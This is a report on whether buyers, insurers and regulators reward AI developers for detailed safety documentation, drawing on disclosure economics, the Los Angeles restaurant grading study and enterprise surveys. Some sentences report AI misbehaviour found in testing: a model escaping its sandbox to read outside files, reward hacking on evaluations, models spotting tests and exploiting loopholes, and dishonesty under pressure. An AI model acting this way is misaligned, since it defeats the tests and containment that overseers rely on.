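# Whether Customers, Governments and Insurers Reward Detailed AI Safety Documentation

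## What is safety documentation, and what would count as a reward for it?

Safety documentation is the written material that an AI developer publishes, or gives to a customer or an authority, about the risks of a model, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. The leading laboratories now produce a lot of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, each issue a report with every major release and keep a standing policy on what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

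People who want developers to write more safety documentation usually give a commercial reason as well as a moral one. They argue that thorough documents earn trust, which leads to sales, government contracts, cheaper insurance, easier hiring and more lenient regulators. The main drawbacks are slower launches and the awkwardness of publishing one's own bad results. Whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks depends on what the documents contain, who can use them, and what counts as a reward.

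### The documents and their readers

The basic form of safety documentation is the system card, a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.6 card as a detailed account of how it studied and reduced the release's safety risks before launch. A model card is similar but shorter, and often covers a narrower tool. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for a classifier of child sexual abuse images alongside the system cards for its general models.

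A safety framework is a policy rather than a report. In it, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and commits to certain steps if it finds them. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. Most such measures are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post, gives an example of a framework in use. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company's framework therefore required stronger safeguards.

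Risk reports cover a developer's whole range of models at a given date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, consists largely of one long argument in numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A list of limitations and an overall assessment follow the argument. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version.

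Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is an example of a full card. Anthropic has since upgraded both models to version 5.2, but the format carries over. The card runs past 200 pages and covers seven areas, the first of which is catastrophic risk. Panels of experts used the model to work out chemical and biological attack scenarios and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel one.

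The other areas are cybersecurity, the handling of harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, alignment (whether it does what its developer and users intend), the model's own welfare, and capabilities. Alignment takes up about 50 pages. Capabilities take up 40, mostly benchmark scores that would suit a sales brochure. Much of the rest would not. For example, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and found the model less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, but an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment it was running in, to read files outside it.

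Each reader needs only part of this documentation. A company that plans to let the model read incoming e-mail will want the results on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model processes. A government agency has similar concerns and is also interested in the findings on misuse. An insurer presumably cares most about incidents and how well the safeguards hold. Job candidates who worry about the technology are more likely to read the framework and the risk report, and researchers want the methods. Anthropic maintains a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

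Some of these readers will struggle to understand the documents. The nonprofit Partnership on AI warned in *Shaping AI Transparency Processes with NIST* (2026), its report on a listening session with the US standards agency, that documents only specialists can interpret make transparency "performative".

### From a document to a payoff

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the case that disclosure can pay, through insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. They treat a firm's doubts about AI as a cost, and write the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

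RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected financial return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely the outcomes could vary), and λ measures how much the firm dislikes uncertainty. Good documentation would reduce σ. Suppose a firm expects a return of 10 from a model, with σ at 4 and λ at 0.5, so the project is worth 8 to it. If the documentation settles enough doubts to halve σ, the project is worth 9, and the developer can hope to capture part of the extra 1 in its price. With λ at 0.1, the same documentation adds only 0.2. Tomei and colleagues think that λ is low during AI hype cycles, which would make documentation worth less to firms at those times. Documentation also competes with unlimited indemnities, promises to cover customers' losses, which vendors have offered to keep sales up.

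The formula leaves out how a document gets from the developer's website into a firm's estimate of σ. Spelled out, the trust-building argument has four steps:

1. The reader sees the document.
2. The reader can judge it, at least well enough to tell a thorough one from a thin one.
3. The reader prefers the developer with the better one.
4. The reader acts on that preference in a way that brings the developer money (a sale, a lower premium) or freedom (a lighter hand from a regulator).

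All four conditions have to hold, so if half the remaining buyers dropped out at each step, one in sixteen would be left.

Customers may buy an AI product without seeing its safety documentation. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the prospectus that Anthropic filed before its planned share sale. Anthropic explains there that Claude spreads through workplaces because individuals who "experience Claude's value firsthand become advocates within their organizations". Someone who likes using Claude at home could lobby a manager for it and never have opened a system card.

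Judging safety documentation is hard even for experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's marginal risk judgements "a function of vibes". He disputed the company's conclusion that AI had not sped up its research enough to cross a threshold, for which it looks for a sustained doubling of pace. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had just estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times, possibly as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, so the objection isn't decisive, but a purchasing manager would have no way to judge who was right. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the 5.2 models' outputs mentioned a suspicion of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic itself says this makes the models' behaviour in real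 use harder to predict.

Even a reader who can judge the documentation may not reward it. A longer document contains more bad news, which may scare buyers off, although the economic theory of unravelling holds that they should read a rival's silence as worse news still. A reader who prefers the fuller document may also buy on other grounds. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's card "stingy" beside Anthropic's. He is about as attentive a reader as system cards have, yet he based his recommendations on which model did each job better, choosing GPT-5.5 for factual queries and web searches and Claude Opus 4.7 for open-ended work.

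### Four things that people run together

Much of the evidence for the trust argument concerns something other than documentation, so it helps to keep four things apart.

A model's safety depends on how it behaves, which the startup Gray Swan tests from outside. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a UA.News article relaying TechCrunch, gives Gray Swan's figures for reward hacking, which means gaming a test to get a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios, and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures would be the same if neither company had published any safety documentation.

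Safety documentation is what a developer discloses about safety, and a developer can document a weakness well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in tests without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

A certificate is an outside auditor's statement that an organisation meets a standard. ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, so an auditor who certifies a developer to it vouches for the management process and not for any particular model. Anthropic's website menu follows this distinction, listing its transparency pages and safety framework under one heading and security and compliance under another.

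Use restrictions limit what customers may do with a model. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, but its filters block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity work and pass those requests to another Claude model. Organisations have to apply to use Mythos, which is more permissive.

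Credit for one of these is easily given to another. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave OpenAI "kudos" for admitting that Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which is praise for documentation but not a purchase. Partnership on AI states that responsible adoption of AI correlates with return on investment. Even if the correlation is solid, it concerns the companies that adopt AI, not the system cards of the developers who sell to them. A customer who demands a security certificate and then signs has rewarded the certificate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists price, data retention and safeguards as the customer feedback that the release addresses, so customers had noticed the restrictions. Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests for version 5.2 than for 5.1, and any resulting rise in sales will be due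 to the looser filter.

### A test for rewards

A gain counts as a reward for documentation only if it meets three conditions. Someone must be able to measure it, in money, time, people or legal treatment. The documentation must have caused it. And it must be larger than what a thin document would have earned. Put as a subtraction:

reward = R(detailed document) − R(thin document)

where R is what the developer gets from a given group, and the model, the price, the certificates and the restrictions stay the same on both sides. The comparison with a thin document matters because many buyers and some laws require a document of some kind. Comparing a detailed card with no card at all would credit the extra 150 pages with what the first 50 had already earned.

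Causation is the hardest condition to meet. Anthropic publishes long cards, and The New Republic reports that its revenue rose by 1,300 percent in a year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026. The company published a risk report and at least two system cards that quarter. Neither the rise nor the slowdown reveals much about the effect of documentation, because the models, prices and competition changed too. A clean experiment would sell one model to similar buyers under two different documents. Fable and Mythos are nearly the reverse, since they share one model and one system card but have different levels of restriction. Differences in demand between them therefore reflect the restrictions and vetting, not the documentation.

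Without an experiment, the numbers that can be signs of a reward differ for each group of readers. Each number is compared with that of a similar developer with less detailed documents, or of the same developer at a time when its documents were less detailed.

| Group | What would show a reward |
|---|---|
| Business buyers | A higher share of bids won, a higher price for the same model, fewer weeks from first contact to signature |
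| Government agencies | Contracts won on points given for documentation |
| Insurers | A lower premium, a higher limit, or cover that the insurer would otherwise refuse |
| Job candidates | More accepted offers, acceptance at lower pay, fewer departures |
| Regulators | Smaller penalties, fewer or shorter investigations, lighter conditions |
| Researchers | Nothing direct; their verdicts matter if they sway one of the other groups |

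The table excludes survey answers because what buyers say they value (their stated preference) is often a poor guide to what they pay for (their revealed preference). Buyers can say they value safety without spending anything on it.

Whether detailed documentation is rewarded also depends partly on how the buyer uses it. A buyer can make the document a pass-or-fail requirement, which means it must be supplied but isn't graded, or a scored criterion that helps rank the offers. For example, a tender might give 50 points for price, 40 for quality and 10 for safety documentation. Developer A gets 45, 34 and 9, a total of 88, and beats Developer B, which gets 46, 35 and 4, a total of 85. If the buyer instead made documentation a pass-or-fail requirement, both developers would pass, their scores would fall to 79 and 81, and B would win with the less detailed document. A's extra work would gain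 it nothing, even though the buyer could truthfully say that it insists on safety documentation.

Legal duties are often pass-or-fail. According to Partnership on AI, the EU AI Act's transparency provisions require AI providers to give the companies that deploy their systems enough documentation for those companies to meet their own obligations. Once the documentation is sufficient, the provider has no legal reason to improve it. It may still have a practical reason, because a buyer's lawyers can approve a clear document faster than a vague one that they have to send back, which speeds up the sale. But candour can count against a developer under a pass-or-fail requirement, if a reviewer with a checklist objects to a sandbox escape that a less forthcoming developer would have left out.

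## When should a market reward a company for disclosing more?

A buyer with a checklist may penalise a developer for candour, but economists have a well-known argument that an ordinary market should reward it. If buyers know that some sellers are withholding information, they will suspect that those sellers' quality is low and pay them less. The better sellers in that group then have a reason to disclose, which lowers buyers' opinion of the rest. Economists call this process unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked it out in 1981. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, write that voluntary and compulsory disclosure lead to the same outcome as long as sellers can prove their quality at no cost.

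### Unravelling among five developers

Suppose five AI developers have models whose safety is worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to buyers. Each developer knows its own figure and can either publish a report that proves it or publish nothing. Buyers pay the proven figure to developers that publish. They can't tell the silent developers apart, so they pay each one the average figure for the silent group.

Suppose five developers sell products worth 1 to 5 to buyers, who pay each silent developer the average value of all the silent ones. If publishing is free and everyone starts out silent, each developer gets a price of 3. Developers 4 and 5 can get more by publishing, so they do. The average for the remaining three falls to 2, so developer 3 publishes to get 3. The average for the last two is then 1.5, so developer 2 publishes to get 2. Only developer 1 is still silent, and buyers pay it 1 whether or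 not it publishes. Every developer but the worst has disclosed, without any law requiring it.

The process stalls if publishing has a downside, such as a delayed launch, extra staff work or bad headlines, or if some buyers draw no conclusion from silence. The table shows both cases. In its last row, half the buyers pay any silent developer 3, the average of the whole market, and the other half pay the average of the silent developers only. A silent developer gets the mean of the two prices.

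| Case | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Silent at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing costs 0.8 | Silence pays 3. Developers 5 (net 4.2) and 4 (net 3.2) publish | Silence pays 2. Developer 3 publishes (net 2.2) | Silence pays 1.5. Developer 2 would net 1.2 and stays silent | 1 and 2 |
| Publishing costs 1.2 | Silence pays 3. Developer 5 publishes (net 3.8); developer 4 would net 2.8 and waits | Silence pays 2.5. Developer 4 publishes (net 2.8) | Silence pays 2. Developer 3 would net 1.8 and stays silent | 1, 2 and 3 |
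| Publishing is free, half the buyers read silence as average | Silence pays 3. Developers 5 and 4 publish | Silence pays 2.5. Developer 3 publishes | Silence pays 2.25. Developer 2 would get 2 and stays silent | 1 and 2 |

There is a simple rule behind the first two rows. If developers 1 to q are all silent, their average is (1 + q)/2, so developer q publishes at cost c only if

q − c > (1 + q)/2, which is the same as q > 1 + 2c

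Every extra 0.5 of cost therefore silences roughly one more developer, and at a cost of 2 nobody publishes at all.

Disclosure in this example moves money between developers without creating any. With free publishing, the five prices add up to 15 before and after. Developer 5 gains 2, developer 4 gains 1, developer 3 is unaffected, and the bottom two lose what the top two gained. When publishing costs 0.8, developer 3 publishes and nets 2.2, which is less than the 3 it earned when nobody published but 0.2 more than it would now earn by staying silent. So disclosure can pay for every developer that discloses, even though an average one would have preferred that nobody start. In a real market, disclosure might bring in new money if firms that had stayed away out of uncertainty began to buy, as Tomei and colleagues expect.

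The big laboratories all publish something, so unravelling among them would have to work on particular entries. If three system cards report how often a model falls for prompt injection and a fourth does not, buyers should assume that the fourth model does badly. That inference holds only if buyers can verify the claims, notice what is missing, understand what they read, and care about the quality that the document describes.

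### Claims that buyers cannot check

If the same five developers could each announce a number without proof, all five would announce 5. Buyers would know this, so they would ignore the announcements and pay everyone 3. An unverifiable claim gets little weight because the worst seller can make it as easily as the best one.

A penalty can change that. Developer 1 stands to gain up to 4 by passing itself off as a 5. If buyers or regulators catch one such lie in ten, the penalty has to exceed 40 to make honesty the better choice, and it has to be larger if they catch fewer. An auditor's certificate is another solution, if it covers what the buyer is worried about.

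Outsiders can check only some claims about frontier AI. Groups such as METR and Gray Swan test models, but a buyer can't rerun Anthropic's panel of biologists. Grossman and Milgrom also assume that sellers know the quality of their own products, which AI developers may not. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected, and even an honest developer can't prove its model's quality if it doesn't know it.

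Bad news is easier to believe than good news because a developer has little reason to invent it. If a developer reports that its model is less honest under pressure than the previous one, a buyer can accept the finding without an audit. Disclosures of dangerous capabilities are an exception because they can also advertise the model. When OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, it admitted a risk but also told potential customers, such as banks' security teams, that the model is extremely good at security work.

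### Buyers who overlook what is missing

The last row of the table describes fairly well how people behave in experiments. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) uses a simple laboratory game in which a sender decides whether to disclose private information and a receiver then chooses an action. The researchers also asked both players what they believed the other would do.

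Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. If receivers had been fully sceptical, withholding would have gained senders nothing, and nearly all of them would have stopped. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't been shown, at least until they had received repeated feedback. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond, and on average their expectations were right. A column on VoxEU, an economic policy site, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence".

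A corporate buyer with lawyers may be warier than a participant in an experiment. But feedback matters, and buyers of AI models get very little of it. A company that buys a model rarely finds out what the developer left out of the system card, and when something goes wrong, it may be unable to tell whether the missing information would have warned it. It also buys a model a few times a year at most, so it has few chances to learn.

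### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The best-known field test of disclosure comes from restaurants. Los Angeles County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but diners hadn't seen the scores. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. A month later the county's board voted unanimously to make restaurants display their health inspection grade on a card in the window, with an A for 90 points or more. The rule took effect on January 16, 1998.

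Few markets seem better suited to the theory than restaurants, because a public inspector verifies the claim, customers can read it in a second on the way in, and they want to avoid food poisoning. Jin and Leslie could also treat the change as something close to an experiment. Inspections happened at random times, and cities within the county adopted the rule at different dates, so they could compare restaurants that had cards with similar ones still waiting for theirs. They matched inspection records to confidential sales-tax data and followed 13,544 restaurants each quarter from 1996 to 1998.

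Before hygiene grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Once posting the cards was compulsory, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in roughly $260,000 a year, so an A was worth nearly $15,000 a year. This is the kind of reward for disclosure that advocates of safety documentation have in mind.

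The results were different in cities that had not yet adopted the rule. Inspectors there issued the same cards, but restaurants could choose whether to post them. Restaurants with an A gained 3.3%, and those with a B or a C did not do significantly worse. Jin and Leslie suspect that diners who saw no card assumed the inspector had not visited yet, because news coverage had stressed that posting was compulsory. A restaurant with a B could then pass for an A by not posting its card. A gap in an AI developer's documentation can also have many innocent explanations. The test may still be running, the result may be in another document, or publishing it might help attackers. A reader can't tell whether a redacted paragraph in Anthropic's risk report hides a weakness or protects a safeguard.

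Grading had side effects that bear on the AI case as well:

- Scores bunched at exactly 90 after the cards came in. Jin and Leslie think that inspectors were ignoring a violation here and there to spare a restaurant a B. Once a grade is worth $15,000, there is pressure on whoever gives it.
- A restaurant had no commercial reason to improve from 91 to 99, since both earn the same letter. The grade was a scored criterion up to 90 and a pass-or-fail requirement after that.
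- Restaurant prices in the Los Angeles area fell relative to those in other regions, perhaps because diners became more willing to try unfamiliar places. Jin and Leslie call this evidence merely suggestive, but it means that customers may have kept part of the gain.

Whether the food became safer is a separate question. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised hygiene scores by about 5%. They later wrote in the magazine Choices that only 25% of the city's restaurants had the equivalent of an A before the cards arrived, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Their most famous claim was that the cards also cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Policymakers widely used this claim when they debated similar schemes, and close to thirty jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grading.

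Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined that claim with much longer runs of data, including hospital admissions from 1983 to 2009. They found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch, and that illness was already falling when the cards came in. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell from 20.0 to 16.1 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles County, and from 20.3 to 12.0 in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. The researchers also applied the original method to the Southern Californian counties outside Los Angeles, none of which had changed their grading policy in those years, and got an "effect" of about a quarter, the same size as in Los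 Angeles. According to Ho and colleagues, a second study of the hospital data, *Impact of restaurant hygiene grade cards on foodborne-disease hospitalizations in Los Angeles* (Simon and colleagues, 2005), has the same problems.

In their reply (2019), Jin and Leslie stood by the decline but conceded that it is clear only in comparison with central and northern California, and is insignificant in comparison with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have spilled over into neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, questioned whether the cards could have cut illness by a fifth throughout Southern California at once. So wide an effect seems unlikely from grade cards posted in one county, and an egg-borne outbreak that was already dying down is the likelier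 explanation.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so the effect on sales remains the best-supported part of the Los Angeles story. Diners spent more at restaurants with an A, but nobody has securely shown that they got sick less often as a result. Similarly, if safety documentation helped AI companies sell more, that wouldn't show that it had made AI any safer.

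The restaurant study was also unusual in finding such large effects. Jin and David Dranove surveyed the wider field in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010) and asked, among other things, why sellers so often fail to disclose voluntarily when theory predicts they will. Ho and colleagues describe the evidence on disclosure as mixed. Report cards on American nursing homes led patients to choose higher-rated homes, but the effect was "minimal". School grades affected house prices until it became clear how much the grades fluctuated. Report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. The heart surgery case is the most worrying precedent for system cards, because a developer that knows which numbers buyers look at could choose its tests the way those hospitals chose their patients.

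Buyers may struggle to interpret system cards because each developer picks its own tests and thresholds. A restaurant hygiene card, by contrast, shows one letter in a standard format, on a scale that all restaurants share. Tomei and colleagues argue for standardised AI disclosures, which would at least let buyers compare developers. A standard format would put the most candid developers at some disadvantage, though, because it would leave out most of what they now disclose beyond what their rivals do.

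### Safety that client firms pay for

A company earns nothing from even a perfectly clear document if it describes a quality that buyers don't care about. Business customers care about the harms that fall on them. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose the customer or pay a fine. If the same model helps a stranger plan an attack with a pathogen, the agency is no worse off than anybody else. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the formula they use for risk-adjusted value has this gap too. Its expected return is the buyer's private return, which leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone adds it. Buyers therefore have the weakest private reason to pay for protection against catastrophic risk.

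For the harms that do land on customers, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, has worked out how much a developer would spend to prevent them. Tsoy's model has one provider, which sells access to an AI model, and several client firms that compete with one another, like rival travel agencies. The client firms bear all the costs of accidents. The moves come in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety, for instance by collecting more training data. This benefits every client.
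2. Each client bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add on its own account, which benefits only itself.
4. The clients decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

The provider bears no direct loss when its model misbehaves. It invests in safety because a safer model saves clients money, so they will pay a higher fee. Each client and the provider bargain over how to split what they gain together from dealing with each other, compared with what both would have if that client went without the model. The provider's share of that gain is φ, a number between 0 and 1 that represents its bargaining power.

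The provider spends too little on safety because it pays the full cost before bargaining begins and then recovers only a share, φ, of the value to its clients. Suppose spending 1 more on safety would save each of five clients 0.3, or 1.5 in total. The spending is worthwhile overall, but if φ is 0.5, the provider recovers only 0.75, so it doesn't spend the money.

Tsoy's formula puts a size on the shortfall. If safety data cost the provider and the clients the same, the clients pay by subscription, and they are still doing some safety training of their own, the provider's level of investment is

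n = (m · φ · ρ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

where m is the number of clients and ρ, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general-purpose data carry over to each client's particular task. On this scale n = 1 means no extra safety training. With eight clients and both φ and ρ at 0.5, the provider chooses (8 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 4. The level that would maximise the profits of the provider and its clients taken together leaves out φ, and comes to (8 × 0.5)² = 16. The clients would collectively be willing to pay for the difference, but each one bargains alone, and so the offer never gets made.

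Competition among the clients works in the opposite direction. A client that makes its own chatbot safer takes business from its rivals, so clients generally spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits. When the clients leave all the safety training to the provider and compete fiercely, competition can also increase the provider's investment, because a safer model is then worth more to each of them. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest. A provider that charges by subscription invests more than one that charges by the token (the unit of text that a model processes), because a charge per token makes clients use the model less.

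Documents play no part in this model because the clients already know how safe the provider's AI is. Real clients don't, which suggests a role for documentation that Tsoy doesn't explore. If clients could confirm only half of what the provider's safety work saves them, and paid only for that half, φ would in effect fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The formula would then give (8 × 0.25 × 0.5)² = 1, or no extra safety training. A document that convinced clients of the other half would restore the fee and make the investment worthwhile again. Even then the provider would stop at 4, far short of 16, because documentation wouldn't change how the clients and the provider split the gain.

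The model has only one provider, whereas real clients can threaten to switch. More importantly, Tsoy limits it to what he calls lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, which become predictably rarer as a developer adds training data. It does not cover catastrophic risks. The fee can only reflect losses that clients expect to suffer themselves, so a provider that spent heavily on preventing a pandemic could not use that spending to negotiate a higher fee.

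## Do customers choose AI models by their safety documentation?

In surveys, corporate buyers often name security or safety among their reasons for choosing an AI model, but their purchases depend much more on how well the model does the job, especially writing software. The surveys rarely make clear what buyers mean by "security", though most of the evidence suggests that they mean the protection of their own data.

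### The reasons buyers give

The survey result that best supports the trust argument comes from *2024* (2024), a report on corporate use of generative AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo asked IT decision-makers what motivates their organisations to move to a new language model. Security and safety came first at 46%, followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). When Menlo surveyed buyers again in mid-2025, the order was nearly the reverse. According to *Changing of the guard*, an article on the results by the German news site heise, 61% gave performance as a reason for switching provider, 36% gave price, and only 22% gave security and compliance.

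Menlo invests in Anthropic, which benefits whether customers say they choose models for safety or for performance, since it is known for its safety work and was also ahead on performance in 2025. The bigger problem is that the two surveys had different questions and respondents.

| | 2024 survey | 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | September 24 to October 8, 2024 | June 30 to July 10, 2025 |
| Respondents | 600 US IT decision-makers at firms with 50 or more employees | 150 technical decision-makers at firms with 5,000 or more employees, and at startups with at least $5 million in venture funding |
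| Decision they explained | Moving to a new model | Switching provider |
| Nearest option to safety | "Security and safety" | "Security and compliance" |

The people in the 2025 sample build AI applications, so they probably care more about performance than a typical IT department does. The option also no longer included the word "safety". The fall from 46% to 22% therefore doesn't show that buyers lost interest in safety.

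The 2024 ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks. With 600 randomly chosen respondents, each percentage would have a margin of error of about four points, so the top four reasons were practically tied. The percentages add up to 173, so respondents could give several reasons, and Menlo offered two options to buyers who wanted a better model, performance and expanded capabilities. Depending on how many respondents chose both, between 42% and 83% chose at least one. Security and safety may have come first only because Menlo divided the buyers who wanted a better model between two options.

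The 2025 figures have a different weakness, a possibly very small sample. Only 11% of respondents, about 17 people, had switched provider in the past year. The 22% who named security and compliance were about four people if Menlo asked only those who had switched, or 33 if it asked everyone.

Answers also depend heavily on what the customer is buying. In the 2024 survey, 44% gave price as a reason to move to a new model, but only 1% named it as a concern when they chose an AI application. When Menlo Ventures explained why companies had actually moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that year, it said that the new model had become state-of-the-art, without mentioning safety.

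Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in OpenAI, runs a similar survey. Its January report, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), covers 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. The executives came from a vendor's database and were not a random sample, so they may be further along with AI than most. Of their companies, 65% preferred to buy from incumbents when an incumbent offered a solution, citing trust among their reasons.

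The finding concerns applications such as Microsoft's Copilot, not the choice between laboratories, so it does little to support the case for documentation. The other two reasons were integration with existing systems and simpler procurement. A firm that has bought from Microsoft for twenty years trusts it because of that history, and a startup can't make up the difference with a longer system card. If anything, a preference for established suppliers works against a newcomer that documents its models well.

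Later surveys from 2026 suggest more emphasis on cost. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), based on a September survey of organisations with 100 or more employees, found that 23% named the cost per million tokens as a factor in choosing AI infrastructure, up from 11% a month earlier. Either buyers' priorities changed quickly or monthly surveys of this kind are noisy, so a single ranking is weak evidence.

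### What buyers mean by security

A buyer who ticks "security" could be thinking of how the model behaves, which a system card covers, or of data protection, such as how long the supplier stores prompts and who can read them.

Most of the indirect evidence suggests that customers look at data protection. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026), from a news site that covers payments and corporate finance, argues that a contract's data retention terms can matter more than benchmark scores. In Menlo's 2024 survey, data privacy hurdles contributed to 21% of failed pilots, and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) contributed to 15%.

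The a16z surveys also support this. In 2024, a16z found that one reason companies liked open-source models, which they can run on their own machines, was control. It defined control as the security of proprietary data and an understanding of why models produce certain outputs. Understanding outputs is about as close as any topic in these surveys comes to the subject of a system card. In its 2025 survey, a16z again linked large companies' use of open-source models to data security and compliance. By January 2026, data security had become a reason to prefer closed models, which surprised Wang and colleagues. Buyers seem to worry about their data whichever kind of model they choose.

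The two meanings overlap in places. Prompt injection could make an AI agent send confidential files to an attacker, so a company might want to see the system card's results on it. But those results take up a few pages of a very long document, and a buyer who wants them has little use for the panels on biological weapons. Corporate security teams mostly rely on questionnaires and certificates instead.

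None of these surveys reports how many buyers had opened a system card, or how many had rejected a model because its card lacked detail. Those two figures would be much better evidence than any ranking of buyers' reasons for choosing a model.

### Transparency scores and market shares

If buyers rewarded documentation, the developers that disclose the most should sell more than their rivals, other things being equal. Two sets of grades allow a rough comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published by Wan, Klyman and colleagues in December 2025, scores 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about training data, computing power, risks and use. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade developers' safety practices.

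Estimates of market share vary with the method. Menlo's next report, *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), combined a survey of 495 US decision-makers with public financial data to estimate company spending on language models. The a16z survey asked executives at very large companies, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* gives the shares they expected for 2026. Ramp, which handles business expenses, counts how many of its customers pay each AI developer. The February figures below for Google and xAI come from Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, and the April figures for the two leaders come from Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026).

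| Developer | Transparency score | Safety grade | Spending share, 2025 (Menlo) | Expected share, 2026 (a16z) | Share of Ramp customers paying, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ | 40% | 18% | 34.4% |
| Google | 41 | C | 21% | 18% | 4.7% |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ | 27% | 53% | 32.3% |
| xAI | 14 | D | not listed | not listed | under 2% |

Menlo's column best supports the claim that transparency sells, because Anthropic leads in both market share and transparency score and xAI doesn't appear. In a16z's column, OpenAI has nearly three times Anthropic's share with a lower transparency score. Each investor's survey puts the laboratory it has invested in first. This needn't be bias, because a16z left out the AI coding startups that buy a lot from Anthropic, while Menlo counted startups as well as large companies. VentureBeat put Google first in September, with 68% of enterprises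 using it in production against 41% for OpenAI, but the Google figure includes Google's cloud services. Ramp's figure for Google is probably too low because, as Ramp notes, Gemini comes bundled with Google Workspace, which many businesses already have.

Even with perfect market data, three large developers are too few to show whether transparency affects sales. Three companies can be ranked in six ways, so their rankings by transparency and by sales have a one-in-six chance of matching even if the two are unrelated. Adding xAI doesn't help much, since it differs from the others in age, sales force and reputation as well as in its disclosures.

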